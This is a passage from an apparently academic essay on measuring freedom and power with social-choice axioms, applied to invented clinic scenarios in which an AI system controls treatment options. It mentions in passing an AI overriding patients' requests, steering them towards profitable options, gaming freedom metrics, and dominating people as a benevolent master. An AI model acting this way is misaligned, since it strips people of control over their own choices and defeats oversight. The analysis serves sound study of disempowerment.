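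Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, rejects any "fixed and final" list of capabilities, because a study of poverty and an assessment of human rights need different lists, and because people's understanding keeps developing. He argues that the public should choose and weigh the capabilities for each purpose through discussion. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, replies that this approach is less neutral than it looks, because Sen treats deliberation as valuable without having reached that judgement through deliberation.

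The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns offers a procedure for researchers who need a list of capabilities. She says they should state and defend the list openly, explain how they arrived at it, and suit it to the context. They should also draw up the ideal list before cutting it down to what the data allow, and check that it leaves out nothing important. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* includes this procedure among the ways of developing Sen's theory.

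A regulator could apply the same ten headings from Nussbaum's list to a clinic's AI system and to one that screens job applicants, and a developer could not drop an axis on which its product did badly. But the headings are so general that someone would still have to decide what "practical reason" requires of a clinic. A system could also push people down to just above every minimum and still pass. Under Sen's approach, patients and the public would choose the axes for each use. The measure would then fit the case, but results for different systems would be hard to compare, and a developer that organised the discussion might steer it. Robeyns's procedure seems the most practical for a developer that has to measure something now, because it would give a regulator a published list and a record of what was left out.

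There is also disagreement about whether trivial or harmful abilities count as capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, which is irrelevant to healthcare unless one of them affects health. Similarly, the five brands in Copies are much the same, but the differences between them matter if a patient cannot tolerate lactose.

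### A model of benefit and assistance

London and Heidari use both a shared list of basic capabilities and the person's own values. They set a minimum for each capability on the list, adjusted for the person's characteristics. The attainable lives that meet every minimum form a smaller set, Q*, which they call the person's real freedom.

On the personal side, London and Heidari describe the value of a life by a vector v(b), with one score for each of the person's considered goals. They keep these goals separate from passing wants, such as a sudden urge to send a text message while drunk. Someone who cares about career and family has two scores, and the model doesn't require a rate of exchange between them. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. Many pairs of lives are therefore unranked, as also happens under effective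 freedom when the possible preferences conflict. An attainable life is maximal if no other attainable life is better.

An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. If Q* contained at least one life before, it still does afterwards.
2. For every life that was maximal before, the person can still attain one that is at least as good on every goal.

The first condition is weak, since a single acceptable life meets it. The second is stricter, but it allows a system to remove any life the person has no reason to choose.

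London and Heidari also distinguish trivial from meaningful benefit. A voice-controlled speaker lets someone play music without picking up a phone. This adds to Q, but for most people it doesn't advance anything they care much about. A system assists someone if it improves their access to basic capabilities, or if it opens a life they value more than one of their maximal lives while leaving them a life at least as good as each of their other maximal lives.

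The model treats five moral failures as ways of getting a person to live by someone else's goals. The clinic examples are invented.

| Failure | What the other party does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | restricts the person for their own good without sufficient grounds | withdraws surgery because recovery is hard, without asking the patient |
| Coercion | uses force or threats it has no right to use | threatens to delay all care unless the patient accepts the drug |
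| Deception | controls what the person knows about their options | hides the fact that surgery is available |
| Exploitation | steers the person for material gain | promotes the most profitable brand |
| Domination | has enough power to get its preferred choice made, whatever the person values | can get the patient to accept any treatment it favours |

Paternalism can be justified. If someone absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, a friend may pull them off, because the friend knows where they want to go, they haven't noticed the mistake, there is no time to explain, and the pull does little harm. An AI system that can message the person and has a day to do so would have time to explain, so it could hardly rely on the same justification.

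The model is less useful against a system that changes what people value, because it holds v fixed. It also covers only adults who are competent at the time of the interaction, and London and Heidari do not currently intend it for automated checks. It gives developers and ethicists a precise vocabulary, but someone still has to find out each person's goals.

### The lives open to the patient

To apply these ideas to the patient, suppose that each treatment leads to a life with the following invented scores out of 10.

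| Treatment | Survival | Free time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgery | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| drug | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| waiting | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The sums are 19, 21 and 18, which matches the patient's present order of preference. All five brands lead to the same life, (7, 7, 7), so the capability set in Copies lies inside the one in Before. Plain inclusion now ranks Before higher, but only because treatments are described by the lives they lead to. It could not rank the two when each brand counted as a separate option.

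The other rules are less reliable here. Volume falls from 433 in Before to 343 in Copies, but the best life scores 21 in both. Both situations also score 2 with a reference point of (5, 5, 5), because surgery and waiting each fall below the reference on one axis and so do not count toward the score.

London and Heidari's second condition forbids the change from Before to Copies if survival, free time and independence are separate goals for the patient. Surgery is then a maximal life, and no brand of the drug matches its score for survival. But their model also allows for people whose values reduce to one number. If this patient adds up the scores, only the drug is maximal, and removing both surgery and waiting breaks neither condition, provided the drug meets the basic minimums. Whether the conditions protect the patient therefore depends on how the patient weighs these goals, which an outsider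 can easily get wrong.

In Override, the result depends on what the measurer counts as attainable. If a treatment counts because the patient can ask for it, the volume stays at 433. If only guaranteed outcomes count, the patient is sure only of the lowest score on each axis, (2, 4, 5), and the volume drops to 40. Even the lower volume leaves out part of the wrong done to the patient. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen argues that the capability framework cannot adequately deal with rights to a fair process. If the system ignored a patient's choice but the lottery happened to select the same drug, the patient would still have reason to complain about the process as well as the risk.

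The list in Before overstates what is attainable for the patient who cannot understand the explanations. This patient could name surgery at random, but could not choose it on the grounds that it offers the best chance of survival. If they always accept the system's advice and the system always advises the drug, their capability set is the same as in Copies, even though all three treatments are still on the list. An AI system that explained the options clearly could enlarge this set without adding any treatments. It would also make the patient dependent on the explanations, and London and Heidari warn that relying on a system for something this important leaves people vulnerable to its errors. A measurer would need to know what the patient could do both with the system and without it.

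Clinic records show which treatment a patient received but not what else the patient could have done, so a measurer would have to ask patients. Two patients on the same drug look identical in the records even if one turned down surgery and the other never understood that it was on offer.

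## Axioms that cannot all hold

Each ranking so far handles some part of the patient example well, so it would be natural to collect the most appealing axioms and look for a ranking that meets them all. Often there isn't one. Anonymity, which leads to counting, and extension, which leads to indirect utility, contradict each other as soon as the patient prefers the drug to surgery:

1. Extension ranks single options by preference, so {drug} ≻ {surgery}.
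2. Anonymity makes all single options tie, so {drug} ~ {surgery}.
3. Both cannot be true, so the two axioms are compatible only if the person is indifferent between all options.

Barberà and colleagues point out that effective freedom leads to the same conflict when everyone ranks two options the same way. If nobody would choose bloodletting over the drug, effective freedom ranks {drug} above {bloodletting}, so anonymity must be given up.

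Strict monotonicity is also hard to combine with preferences. If adding bloodletting to {drug} makes no difference, Nehring and Puppe infer that the person firmly regards the drug as at least as good as bloodletting. Strict monotonicity requires every addition to make a difference, so it rules out such firm preferences.

### Valuing both choice and preference

Giving up anonymity and strict monotonicity may seem a small price, since together with independence they put Copies ahead of Before. But a ranking that follows preferences gets into difficulty if it gives choice even a little value of its own. Puppe (1995), in *Freedom of choice and rational decisions*, considers options with at least two characteristics that vary continuously, such as the dose of a drug and the length of the course. Puppe proves that no ranking meets all five of these conditions:

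- Complete preferences: the person can compare any two options.
- Extension: single-option sets rank by preference.
- Replacement: swapping an option for one that the person likes at least as much never reduces freedom.
- Minimal preference for freedom: every set of two or more options has some smaller subset that gives less freedom.
- Continuity: tiny changes to the options do not suddenly change how sets rank.

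The fourth condition is very weak, because it allows most options in a set to be worthless as long as removing enough options would be a loss.

To see why the conditions conflict, take a patient who can compare every combination of dose and length. Some combinations will be equally good, because a slightly lower dose can make up for a slightly longer course. Call one of them r, and let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be equally good combinations that get closer and closer to r. Replacement implies that the pairs {r, r₁}, {r, r₂} and so on all tie. The minimal preference for freedom implies that {r, r₁} ranks above {r} or above {r₁}, and since these two tie, it ranks above both. Every pair therefore ranks above {r}. But later in the sequence the two courses differ by only a microgram and a few seconds, so the pair is hardly different from r alone. Continuity then requires {r} to rank at least as high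 as {r, r₁}, which contradicts the finding that {r, r₁} ranks above {r}.

This is another form of the problem of copies. Replacement depends only on how good options are, so a ranking that satisfies it can't reflect how similar two equally good options are. Puppe accepts this and argues that variety matters mainly to people who are unsure what they will want later. Without that uncertainty, Puppe finds it unclear what variety would add.

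The conflict can be resolved by dropping one of the conditions. If the minimal preference for freedom is dropped, indirect utility satisfies the rest. If continuity is dropped, sets can be ranked by their best options, then by their second-best options if the best are tied, and so on. Puppe objects that this rule ranks a single treatment above two equally good ones if it is even slightly better than they are, but below them if it is only as good. An AI system could therefore improve the best treatment very slightly and withdraw all the others, and freedom as measured by this rule would increase.

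Without the replacement axiom, a ranking can score a set by adding the value of its best option to a measure of how spread out its options are. Puppe's example measures spread by adding the greatest distance between any two options to the area of the convex hull of all the options. This ranking is complete and continuous, but replacing surgery with a worse treatment can raise the score if the new treatment is different enough from the others.

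The remaining way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that people cannot compare everything. Puppe's example uses a just noticeable difference, a threshold below which a difference in value does not settle which option the person prefers. Comparing two sets means pooling their options, discarding any that are worse than another by at least the threshold, and checking whether either set contains all the options that remain.

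With the earlier values of 10 for the drug, 4 for surgery and 1 for waiting, and the five brands treated as one option, a threshold of 7 leaves the drug and surgery. Before contains both and Copies contains only one, so Before ranks higher. A threshold of 1 leaves only the drug, so the two situations tie. Neither result holds if the brands are listed separately. Before and Copies are then unranked at a threshold of 7, and Copies ranks above Before at a threshold of 1.

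Puppe finds the theorem less surprising than it looks, because people who know exactly what they want, and will still want it when they choose, have little reason to care about having a choice. Trouble comparing options is a sign that someone's preferences are still vague, and they may benefit from putting off the decision.

A referee objected that the minimal preference for freedom may fail when every option in a set is dreadful, since having fewer options might then be better. Puppe replies that the proof needs the condition only near one reasonably good option. The restriction to continuous characteristics matters more in practice. The theorem does not apply to a short list of separate treatments, because continuity holds automatically there. It does apply if the dose and length of a course of treatment can both vary continuously, and to capability sets if people can have slightly more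 or less of at least two functionings.

Puppe's second theorem allows incomplete preferences, so people need not be able to compare all options, but it strengthens other conditions, and again no ranking meets them all. It adds monotonicity, and it uses a version of replacement under which a gain from swapping one option for another must be traceable to a strict preference. It also imposes two forms of continuity. "At least as much freedom" must still hold at the limit when options move gradually towards it, and "more freedom" must still hold after every sufficiently small change.

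The two forms of continuity are the main cause. David Schmeidler proved earlier that if options form a connected region and at least one is strictly preferred to another, the two forms together make preferences complete throughout the region. The first proof then works with small changes. Puppe considers the second form too demanding for incomplete rankings. For example, set inclusion ranks {10 mg, 20 mg} above {10 mg}, but does not rank {10 mg, 20 mg} against {10.001 mg}.

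### Valuing the choice and the result together

Another approach ranks pairs, each consisting of a set and the option the person chooses from it. A patient could then say that getting the drug is better when surgery was also available than when it wasn't. Gravel (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, uses set inclusion to measure freedom and supplements it with preferences.

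A simplified case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the patient takes the drug from each of three lists:

- A: surgery, drug, waiting
- B: surgery, drug
- C: drug, physiotherapy

A and B give the same result, but A contains B and gives more freedom, so A ranks higher. Neither B nor C contains the other, so they are ranked by result, and they tie. A and C tie for the same reason. Transitivity then requires A to tie with B, which contradicts A's higher rank.

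Gravel shows that transitivity is possible only if the preference ordering already agrees with the freedom criterion wherever that criterion applies. Freedom then has value only as a means to something the person prefers anyway. *Ranking opportunity sets on the basis of their freedom of choice* (Gravel 1998) reaches the same conclusion, that transitive preferences of this type must give freedom no intrinsic importance. The 1994 paper shows that it is always possible to meet a weaker requirement, under which strict rankings must be transitive but ties need not be. In the example above, this allows A to rank above B while both tie with C.

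Barberà and colleagues are not very troubled by this theorem, because it depends on the assumption that one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains the other set. A fuller measure of freedom avoids the problem. They describe a rule by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen that gives a set λ₁ points for every option that its best option equals or beats, and λ₂ points for every option it contains. This rule is complete and transitive and trades quality against number at a fixed rate. But if the patient is indifferent between brands, the rule ranks Copies above Before for any positive λ₂, because their best options are equally good and Copies has two more options.

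The axioms still conflict when the preferences of reasonable people replace the patient's own. Jones and Sugden's theorem about the walker shows that anonymity, the principle that adding a significant option increases freedom, and the principle that adding an insignificant one changes nothing cannot all hold. Counting options violates the last principle. Pattanaik and Xu offer two rules based on reasonable preferences, which resolve the conflict differently if no reasonable person is indifferent between options.

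The first rule counts the options that are best for somebody. It satisfies anonymity, but a significant option can add nothing to the score. If every reasonable patient prefers the drug to waiting, a clinic that offers both could withdraw the drug without lowering its score. The second rule also ignores options that everyone finds worse than something in the other set, so it ranks {drug} above {waiting}, which violates anonymity.

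A ranking can also violate transitivity, as ranking by essential options did. In the earlier example, an AI system could replace three old drugs with a new one that everyone prefers, the new drug with two operations, and the operations with the old drugs. The ranking would count all three replacements as gains in freedom, even though patients would end up with the same drugs they started with.

### Taking account of similarity

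Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom for the odd results of counting, and van Hees tries to repair that axiom while keeping anonymity. In the new version, if the same option is added to two tied sets, the set farther from that option ranks higher. If one set already ranks higher, it stays ahead if the new option is at least as distant from it as from the other set.

The repair requires measuring the distance between an option and a whole set. Using the distance to the nearest member, the obvious choice, leads to a contradiction with only four evenly spaced options, such as doses of 10, 20, 30 and 40 milligrams. By anonymity, {10} ties with {40}. If the clinic then adds both middle doses to each set, the ranking of the two enlarged sets depends on which dose it adds first.

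| Order of adding | After the first addition | After the second addition |
|---|---|---|
| 30, then 20 | {10, 30} ≻ {30, 40} | {10, 20, 30} ≻ {20, 30, 40} |
| 20, then 30 | {20, 40} ≻ {10, 20} | {20, 30, 40} ≻ {10, 20, 30} |

After the first dose is added, the set whose original dose is further from it always ranks higher. The second dose is then 10 milligrams from the nearest member of each set, so adding it does not change the order. The two routes therefore end with the same sets in opposite orders. The proof does not use transitivity or completeness.

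Measuring the distance to the furthest member leads to a similar contradiction. So does using a weighted average of the nearest and furthest distances, given five evenly spaced options and a somewhat stronger axiom. Van Hees attributes these contradictions to distance measures that leave out some members of the set.

If we add up the distances to all the members, ranking sets by the total distance between all pairs of their options meets the axioms. But under this ranking, a near-copy can add more than a clearly different option. If a clinic offers doses of 10 and 30 milligrams, adding 20 raises the total by 10 + 10 = 20, while adding 9.9 raises it by 0.1 + 20.1 = 20.2, although hardly anyone could tell 9.9 from 10. An extra axiom that stops near-copies from adding more brings back the contradiction for both the total and the average distance.

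Van Hees points to two approaches that avoid the result, so it does not show that diversity and freedom are incompatible. One is a measure by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu that still uses the nearest member but relies on a weaker independence axiom. The other is to score attributes, as Nehring and Puppe do. Nehring and Puppe also doubt that axioms of this kind suit opportunity sets at all, because the value an option adds depends on what else is in the set. For example, another operation may add value to a list of drugs but not to a list of operations, while the reverse may hold for another drug.

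### When the person does not choose

The best-known impossibility theorem about ranking sets concerns a different situation. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, imagine someone who has an order of preference over options but does not make the final choice. A selection device, which may be random, picks one option from the set. The person knows what is in the set but not how likely each option is. Kannai and Peleg impose two conditions:

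- Dominance: adding an option better than everything in the set makes the set better, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- Weak independence: if one set is better than another, adding the same new option to both does not reverse their order.

With six or more options, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both axioms. The first step is to show that every set must tie with the pair of its best and worst options. Suppose the options are numbered from 1, the best, to 6, the worst, and consider the set {1, 2, 3}. By dominance, {1} is better than {1, 2}, and adding 3 to both shows that {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3}. Similarly, {2, 3} is better than {3}, and adding 1 to both shows that {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. The same argument covers larger sets.

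Now compare {3} with {2, 5}. A complete ranking has to put one of them first or make them tie.

- Suppose {3} is better. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the options between best and worst, which changes nothing, makes {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second set has gained a better option, so dominance says it is better.
- Suppose {2, 5} is at least as good. Then it is better than {4}. Adding 1 to both and filling in makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first set has only gained a worse option, so dominance says it is worse.

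Barberà and colleagues show that if independence must also preserve strict rankings, it contradicts dominance with as few as three options, even without completeness or transitivity. Peter Fishburn noted that ranking sets by total value violates dominance and ranking them by average value violates independence. Surprisingly, no other ranking satisfies both axioms either.

Barberà and colleagues treat this problem separately from the ranking of opportunity sets, because the second half of dominance makes sense only if someone or something other than the person chooses. Patients who pick their own treatment can ignore a bad option, but those whose treatment is picked for them might be given it. Monotonicity, which fits the first case, implies that adding waiting to {surgery, drug} can't do harm, while dominance, which fits the second, implies that it can.

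If an AI system selects the treatment, the clinic's list is no longer an opportunity set, even if its entries are unchanged. Suppose the system picks at random with equal probability, and a patient values surgery at 4, waiting at 1 and the third treatment at 10. The average value to the patient is 5. Removing waiting raises it to 7, and removing surgery as well raises it to 10. A regulator who required the clinic to keep all three treatments on the list would make this patient worse off.

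Even occasional interference can break monotonicity. In Override, removing the option to wait raises the expected value for the same patient from 7.5 to 8.5. If the system ignored only one request in a hundred, removing that option would still help this patient slightly, but it would be a serious loss for a patient who most wants to wait.

However, axioms for selection devices describe how good the patient's prospects are and cannot measure the patient's power. When the system makes every choice, these axioms rank a clinic with only the drug above one with all three treatments, even though the patient decides nothing in either. Kannai and Peleg's theorem matters when nobody outside the system knows how it chooses. When probabilities are available, as in Override, there is no reason to use their conditions, because expected values use more information.

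Barberà and colleagues also show that two different situations can lead to the same ranking. A person who chooses for themselves and cares only about the result ranks a set by its best option, and so does a person who leaves the choice to a device and expects the best result. Indirect utility is the ranking in both cases, so transferring control to an AI system that patients trust completely would not by itself change it.

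In an intermediate case, people make the final choice but don't know which options will still be available. Barberà and colleagues compare this to booking a restaurant whose kitchen may run out of some dishes, and describe a model by Barberà and Birgit Grodal in which extra options serve as backups. Suppose that each treatment on the clinic's list has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, and that going without treatment is worth 0. Before is then worth about 9.4 to the patient who prefers the drug. Copies is worth almost 10, because at least one brand will nearly always be in stock. But the extra brands don't protect the patient if one decision by the AI system can withdraw all five together, and with a 10% chance of that decision, Copies is worth only 9.

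### The price of each way out

The table lists the conditions a measurer might give up and the mistake that giving up each one could cause in an assessment of disempowerment. The last row applies when the system selects.

| Condition given up | Ranking that results | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Single options rank by preference | counting | five brands of one drug outrank three treatments |
| Choice has some value of its own | indirect utility | losing everything except the favourite counts as no loss |
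| Continuity | best option, then second best, and so on | a trivial improvement to the drug outweighs the loss of all alternatives |
| Replacement | best option plus spread | exchanging surgery for something worse but more unusual counts as a gain |
| A significant option always adds freedom | number of options that are best for some reasonable person | withdrawing the treatment everyone prefers counts as no loss |
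| Transitivity | Pattanaik and Xu's second rule | a series of reported gains leads back to the start |
| Near-copies add little | total distance between options | a slightly different dose adds more than a clearly different one |
| Completeness | set inclusion, effective freedom or a just noticeable difference | a serious loss goes unranked because of a small gain elsewhere |
| A better option always improves the set | the worst option alone | removing every good treatment counts as no loss |

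Some of these errors are more serious than others. Most make a loss look like a tie or a gain, and an AI system or its developer could cause such an error deliberately. The error from giving up completeness is usually a missing verdict, which at least gives the measurer a reason to look more closely.

### Whether incomplete rankings are a defect

A corollary of Puppe's first theorem shows that, with two or more continuous characteristics, any ranking that meets the minimal preference for freedom, replacement (with preferences taken from how it ranks single options) and either form of continuity must leave some pairs of sets unranked. Puppe takes this to support Sen's view that comparisons of freedom "must frequently take the form of incomplete orderings". Arrow, by contrast, wanted a complete ordering, which would be more useful to someone choosing between two AI systems for a hospital.

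Allowing incomplete rankings also resolves Kannai and Peleg's problem. They show that, if the number of options is finite, both of their conditions hold for a ranking on which A is at least as good as B only if A's best option is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. This ranking leaves {3} and {2, 5} unranked, which seems right for someone who knows nothing about the device that will choose. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010) leaves sets unranked when the preferences a person might have would rank them in opposite orders.

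Two opportunity sets may be unranked because the measurer does not know enough, for example because nobody has asked patients whether the brand matters to them. That is a reason to collect more information. Alternatively, the person may have lost one thing and gained another, with no fact about how much of one makes up for the other. Ranking the pair anyway would then add someone else's judgement, usually through a choice of weights, so it is more accurate to leave the pair unranked.

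Many comparisons needed to detect disempowerment are easier than this, because they concern the same person before and after a change. Nehring and Puppe compare only pairs in which one set contains the other, and say nothing about trade-offs. Neither Before nor Copies contains the other, but we can compare each with the two lists combined. Adding surgery and waiting to Copies would help a patient who might come to want them, while adding the other four brands to Before would not help a patient who doesn't care about brands. Such a patient has therefore lost something and gained nothing, and we can conclude this without deciding how many brands are worth one treatment.

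Still, incomplete rankings can be abused. Under set inclusion, a clinic that withdraws surgery can avoid a recorded loss by adding any new option, such as a sixth brand. The change is then unranked, and it passes if the regulator rejects only changes that the ranking shows to leave patients worse off. A stricter regulator could reject all unranked changes by requiring the ranking to show that patients are at least as well off. London and Heidari's condition, under which each of a person's best lives must still have an equal or better replacement, is of this stricter type. It protects patients better, but it also blocks changes that many of them would welcome.

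A series of small changes can also reduce people's options without any single change ranking as a loss, because being unranked is not transitive. Suppose a clinic offers surgery, a drug and waiting, then replaces waiting with a second brand of the drug. Inclusion does not rank the two lists. A month later, the clinic drops both brands and brings waiting back, and inclusion does not rank this list against the previous one either. Yet patients are left with only surgery and waiting, which inclusion ranks below the original list. Comparing each new list with the original as well as the previous one would catch this.

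For a large population, researchers can count how many people have clearly lost freedom, how many have clearly gained it, and how many cannot be ranked either way. These counts do not produce a single score, but they show a definite loss for a few people that an average could offset with small gains for everyone else.

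## Freedom and power when other agents act

Every ranking so far starts from a set of options that stays fixed while the person chooses. Often no such set exists, because what a person gets also depends on what others do. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets 2006) describes someone who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets the neighbours hunt there. The walker is still allowed to go, but now risks being shot. Giving others more options can also help a person. If a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets doctors practise modern medicine too, patients may live longer, although their own options have not changed.

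A person can choose any option in an opportunity set. The walker can't choose whether the neighbours hunt, so we can't keep the opportunity set by listing "a walk without hunters" and "a walk among hunters" as separate options.

### Game forms

A game form consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that gives the outcome of every combination of actions. Unlike a game, it leaves out what the players want. In Override, the players are the patient and the AI system.

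| The patient asks for | System obeys | System assigns surgery | System assigns the drug | System assigns waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgery | surgery | surgery | drug | waiting |
| the drug | drug | surgery | drug | waiting |
| waiting | waiting | surgery | drug | waiting |

Bervoets derives two rankings of game forms from axioms. Both use the preferences of the person whose freedom is being assessed, but not those of the other players. Max ranks game forms by the best outcome that could occur. MaxMin ranks them by the best outcome the person can guarantee, which is the best of the worst possible results of each action. For the patient who prefers the drug, Override ties with Before under Max. Under MaxMin, Override is no better than a clinic that offers only waiting, because any request could end in waiting.

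Max's axiom requires that giving other people more options never reduce a person's freedom, while MaxMin's requires that doing so never increase it. Bervoets finds both axioms too extreme, since other people can use free speech to share ideas or to insult. Each ranking also ignores every outcome except one, which is the main weakness of indirect utility. If the clinic's list is fixed, Copies ties with Before.

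*An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets 2009) ranks game forms without using preferences. One of its rankings counts each action's possible outcomes and scores a game form by the smallest count, with lower scores being better. Before scores 1, because each request has one possible result, and Override scores 3. The axioms partly reverse Pattanaik and Xu's, since adding a second possible outcome makes things worse if someone else chooses between the two. But a clinic that forced the drug on everyone would also score 1, the best possible score, and Bervoets treats predictability as only one part of freedom.

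### Menus

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, measure a person's menu, which is the set of outcomes they can reach by varying their own choice, given what everyone else actually does. Each column of the table is a menu for the patient, with three treatments if the system obeys and one if it assigns a treatment. Since the system obeys half the time, the average menu size is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

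Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might have. The five brands in Copies then count as one, provided the patient could never care about the brand. The average menu has three items in Before, two in Override and one in Copies. Counting the items on these menus gives a sensible order, whereas counting those on the clinic's list put Copies first. If the patient might need the only lactose-free brand, Copies scores two.

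Basteck and Lojkine show that if a person is equally likely to have any strict ordering of m outcomes, whatever others want, the average menu size is m times the probability of getting their favourite. Dividing the average menu sizes above by three gives 1 for Before, 2/3 for Override and 1/3 for Copies. Arrow's measure gave the same scores when each treatment was equally likely to be the favourite.

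Measures of voting power are a special case. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter's menu contains two outcomes if their vote decides the result and one if it doesn't, so its average size is 1 plus the probability of being decisive. Suppose that a patient, a doctor and an AI system decide by majority whether to operate. The patient is decisive when the other two disagree. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose discovered in 1946, assumes that the others vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no, so the patient is decisive half the time. The Shapley-Shubik index can be read as assuming that the others have the same unknown probability of voting yes, with every value equally likely, which lowers the patient's probability of being decisive to a third.

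If the AI system always votes with the doctor, the patient is never decisive, even though the voting rule is the same. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover prefer to calculate power from the rule alone. They argue that once a measure includes everyone's interests and pressures, it starts to describe what each person gets instead of what each person can get. Basteck and Lojkine avoid this problem by fixing only the other players' preferences and varying those of the person whose power they measure.

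### Larger menus and better outcomes

Their main theorem connects menus with welfare for rules that determine an outcome from the preferences people report. Such a rule is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting. Override is strategy-proof because people never do worse by asking for the treatment they want. One rule Pareto-dominates another if its outcome is at least as good for everyone, whatever preferences people have, and better for someone in at least one case.

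For strategy-proof rules, the theorem states that one rule Pareto-dominates another exactly when two conditions hold. Everyone's new menu must contain their old one, whatever the others report, and someone's menu must grow in at least one case. The theorem assumes that each person might rank any outcome first. The proof has two parts:

1. A strategy-proof rule always gives people the best item on their menu. If a menu gains items and loses none, its best item is at least as good as before.
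2. Suppose a new rule is at least as good for a patient under every preference, but removes surgery from their menu in some case. The patient might have wanted surgery most. They would have got it under the old rule and would now get something worse, which is a contradiction.

The assumption about first choices matters. If bloodletting could never be anyone's first choice, replacing a clinic that imposes it with one that offers surgery or the drug helps everyone, even though bloodletting is no longer available.

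Under the theorem's assumptions, a developer's claim that an AI system benefits everyone by narrowing their choices cannot hold for every preference people might have. The claim has to rest on what people want now or on mistakes they make when choosing. But the theorem does not determine how freedom should be shared. As Basteck and Lojkine note, a dictatorship also maximises freedom in their sense, because no alternative gives everyone else more without taking some from the dictator. If a measure counts the AI system's freedom alongside people's, an arrangement in which the system decides everything could therefore also count as maximising freedom.

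The restriction to strategy-proof rules is a serious limit. Suppose an AI system secretly draws one of three codes at random each morning. Under the first, patients get what they ask for. Under the second, those who ask for surgery get the drug, those who ask for the drug get waiting, and those who ask for waiting get surgery. The third reverses these swaps. Under each code, the three requests lead to three different treatments, so the menu always has three items. Yet a patient who doesn't know the code has a one-in-three chance of each treatment whatever they ask for. The rule is not strategy-proof, because a patient who wanted the drug and knew that the second code applied would ask for surgery. Basteck and Lojkine also hold other players' behaviour fixed, and leave to future work the cases where others adapt to what a person does.

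### Adding probabilities

The measure gives the wrong result for the secret codes because it calculates the menu after the code is known. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher 2015) instead gives each person a menu of lotteries, based on how others are likely to behave. In Sher's example, the owner of a bicycle can choose any destination within reach. If several people share the bicycle and it is missing a third of the time, each destination becomes a lottery with a 2/3 chance of going there and a 1/3 chance of staying at home. Others need the bicycle at the same time only one time in six, but it is missing more often because people keep it in their rooms in case they want it later. The freedom that sharing provides therefore depends on people's habits as well as the rules.

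Under the secret codes, all three requests lead to the same lottery, so the patient's menu contains only one item. In Override, the requests lead to three different lotteries, each giving the requested treatment a 2/3 chance. *Freedom and Voting Power* (Sher 2018) applies the same idea to elections, where each possible vote gives a voter a different lottery over candidates. With more than two serious candidates, the probability of being decisive is only an upper limit on a voter's power, because a vote can change the result without changing it in the direction the voter wants.

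*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) also uses the probabilities of the person's own choices. Its measure is mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about a person's outcome from knowing that person's strategy. Rommeswinkel's example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law no passenger had to give up a seat to another, but a Black passenger who refused to do so risked being arrested and losing her job. Rosa Parks could refuse or comply, so her opportunity set would include both. But very few passengers dared to refuse, and Rommeswinkel takes the frequency of each action as evidence of how much freedom the institution gave people in that role.

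The two approaches differ when everyone makes the same choice. If every patient at the clinic asks for the drug, Sher's menu of lotteries in Before stays the same, but Rommeswinkel's measure assigns them no freedom. Rommeswinkel's measure could therefore reveal an AI system that steers all patients towards the drug, while effective freedom could not. But the score would be the same if patients all chose the drug because they had read good evidence that it works best. Choice frequencies alone do not show whether people avoid an option because of fear, persuasion or dislike.

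### Power over other people

A menu can also describe what one person can do to another. Suppose three patients take turns choosing from surgery, a drug and physiotherapy, and each treatment is available to only one patient. The second and third patients both prefer surgery to the drug and the drug to physiotherapy.

| First patient takes | Second patient gets | Third patient gets |
|---|---|---|
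| surgery | drug | physiotherapy |
| drug | surgery | physiotherapy |
| physiotherapy | surgery | drug |

The first patient to choose has a menu of three treatments as their freedom and a menu of two as their power over each of the others, who have no power over the first. Basteck and Lojkine prove that when people choose in turn, no one can switch another person between more than two results. The drawback is that the order fixes in advance who has the most freedom. If each person instead starts with one treatment and they trade, everyone can choose from all the treatments in some cases, but one person's choice can determine which of all the treatments another person gets. With four or more people, no efficient rule avoids both drawbacks while also preventing groups from gaining by misreporting their preferences.

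Each row of the Override table shows the system's power over the patient. If the patient asks for the drug, the system can still bring about any of the three treatments.

### The benevolent master

Basteck and Lojkine mention that the slave of a benevolent master may enjoy high welfare without any power. If the master makes good choices for the slave, the slave's menu has one item, so the measure detects the lack of power. The lack of power is harder to detect if the master lets the slave choose, because the slave's menu may then be as large as a free person's.

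The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that such a slave is still unfree, because one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices, even if it never does. He compares the dominated agent to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. Another of his examples, in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, is the American colonies, which objected to the British crown's power to tax them without consent even though the crown did not always use it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to a superintelligent AI system that cares about people. People would keep their choices only as long as the system allowed it, as pets do with a kind owner.

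Suppose the clinic in Before gives an AI system control of its treatment list, and the system leaves the list alone. The patient's menu under the system's actual policy still has three items, so it shows no loss. The system's menu for the patient does change, because the system could withdraw the drug, which would leave this patient with surgery, or withdraw both treatments, which would leave only waiting. The next table assumes that the system could also restore treatments in Copies and choose which treatment to assign in Override.

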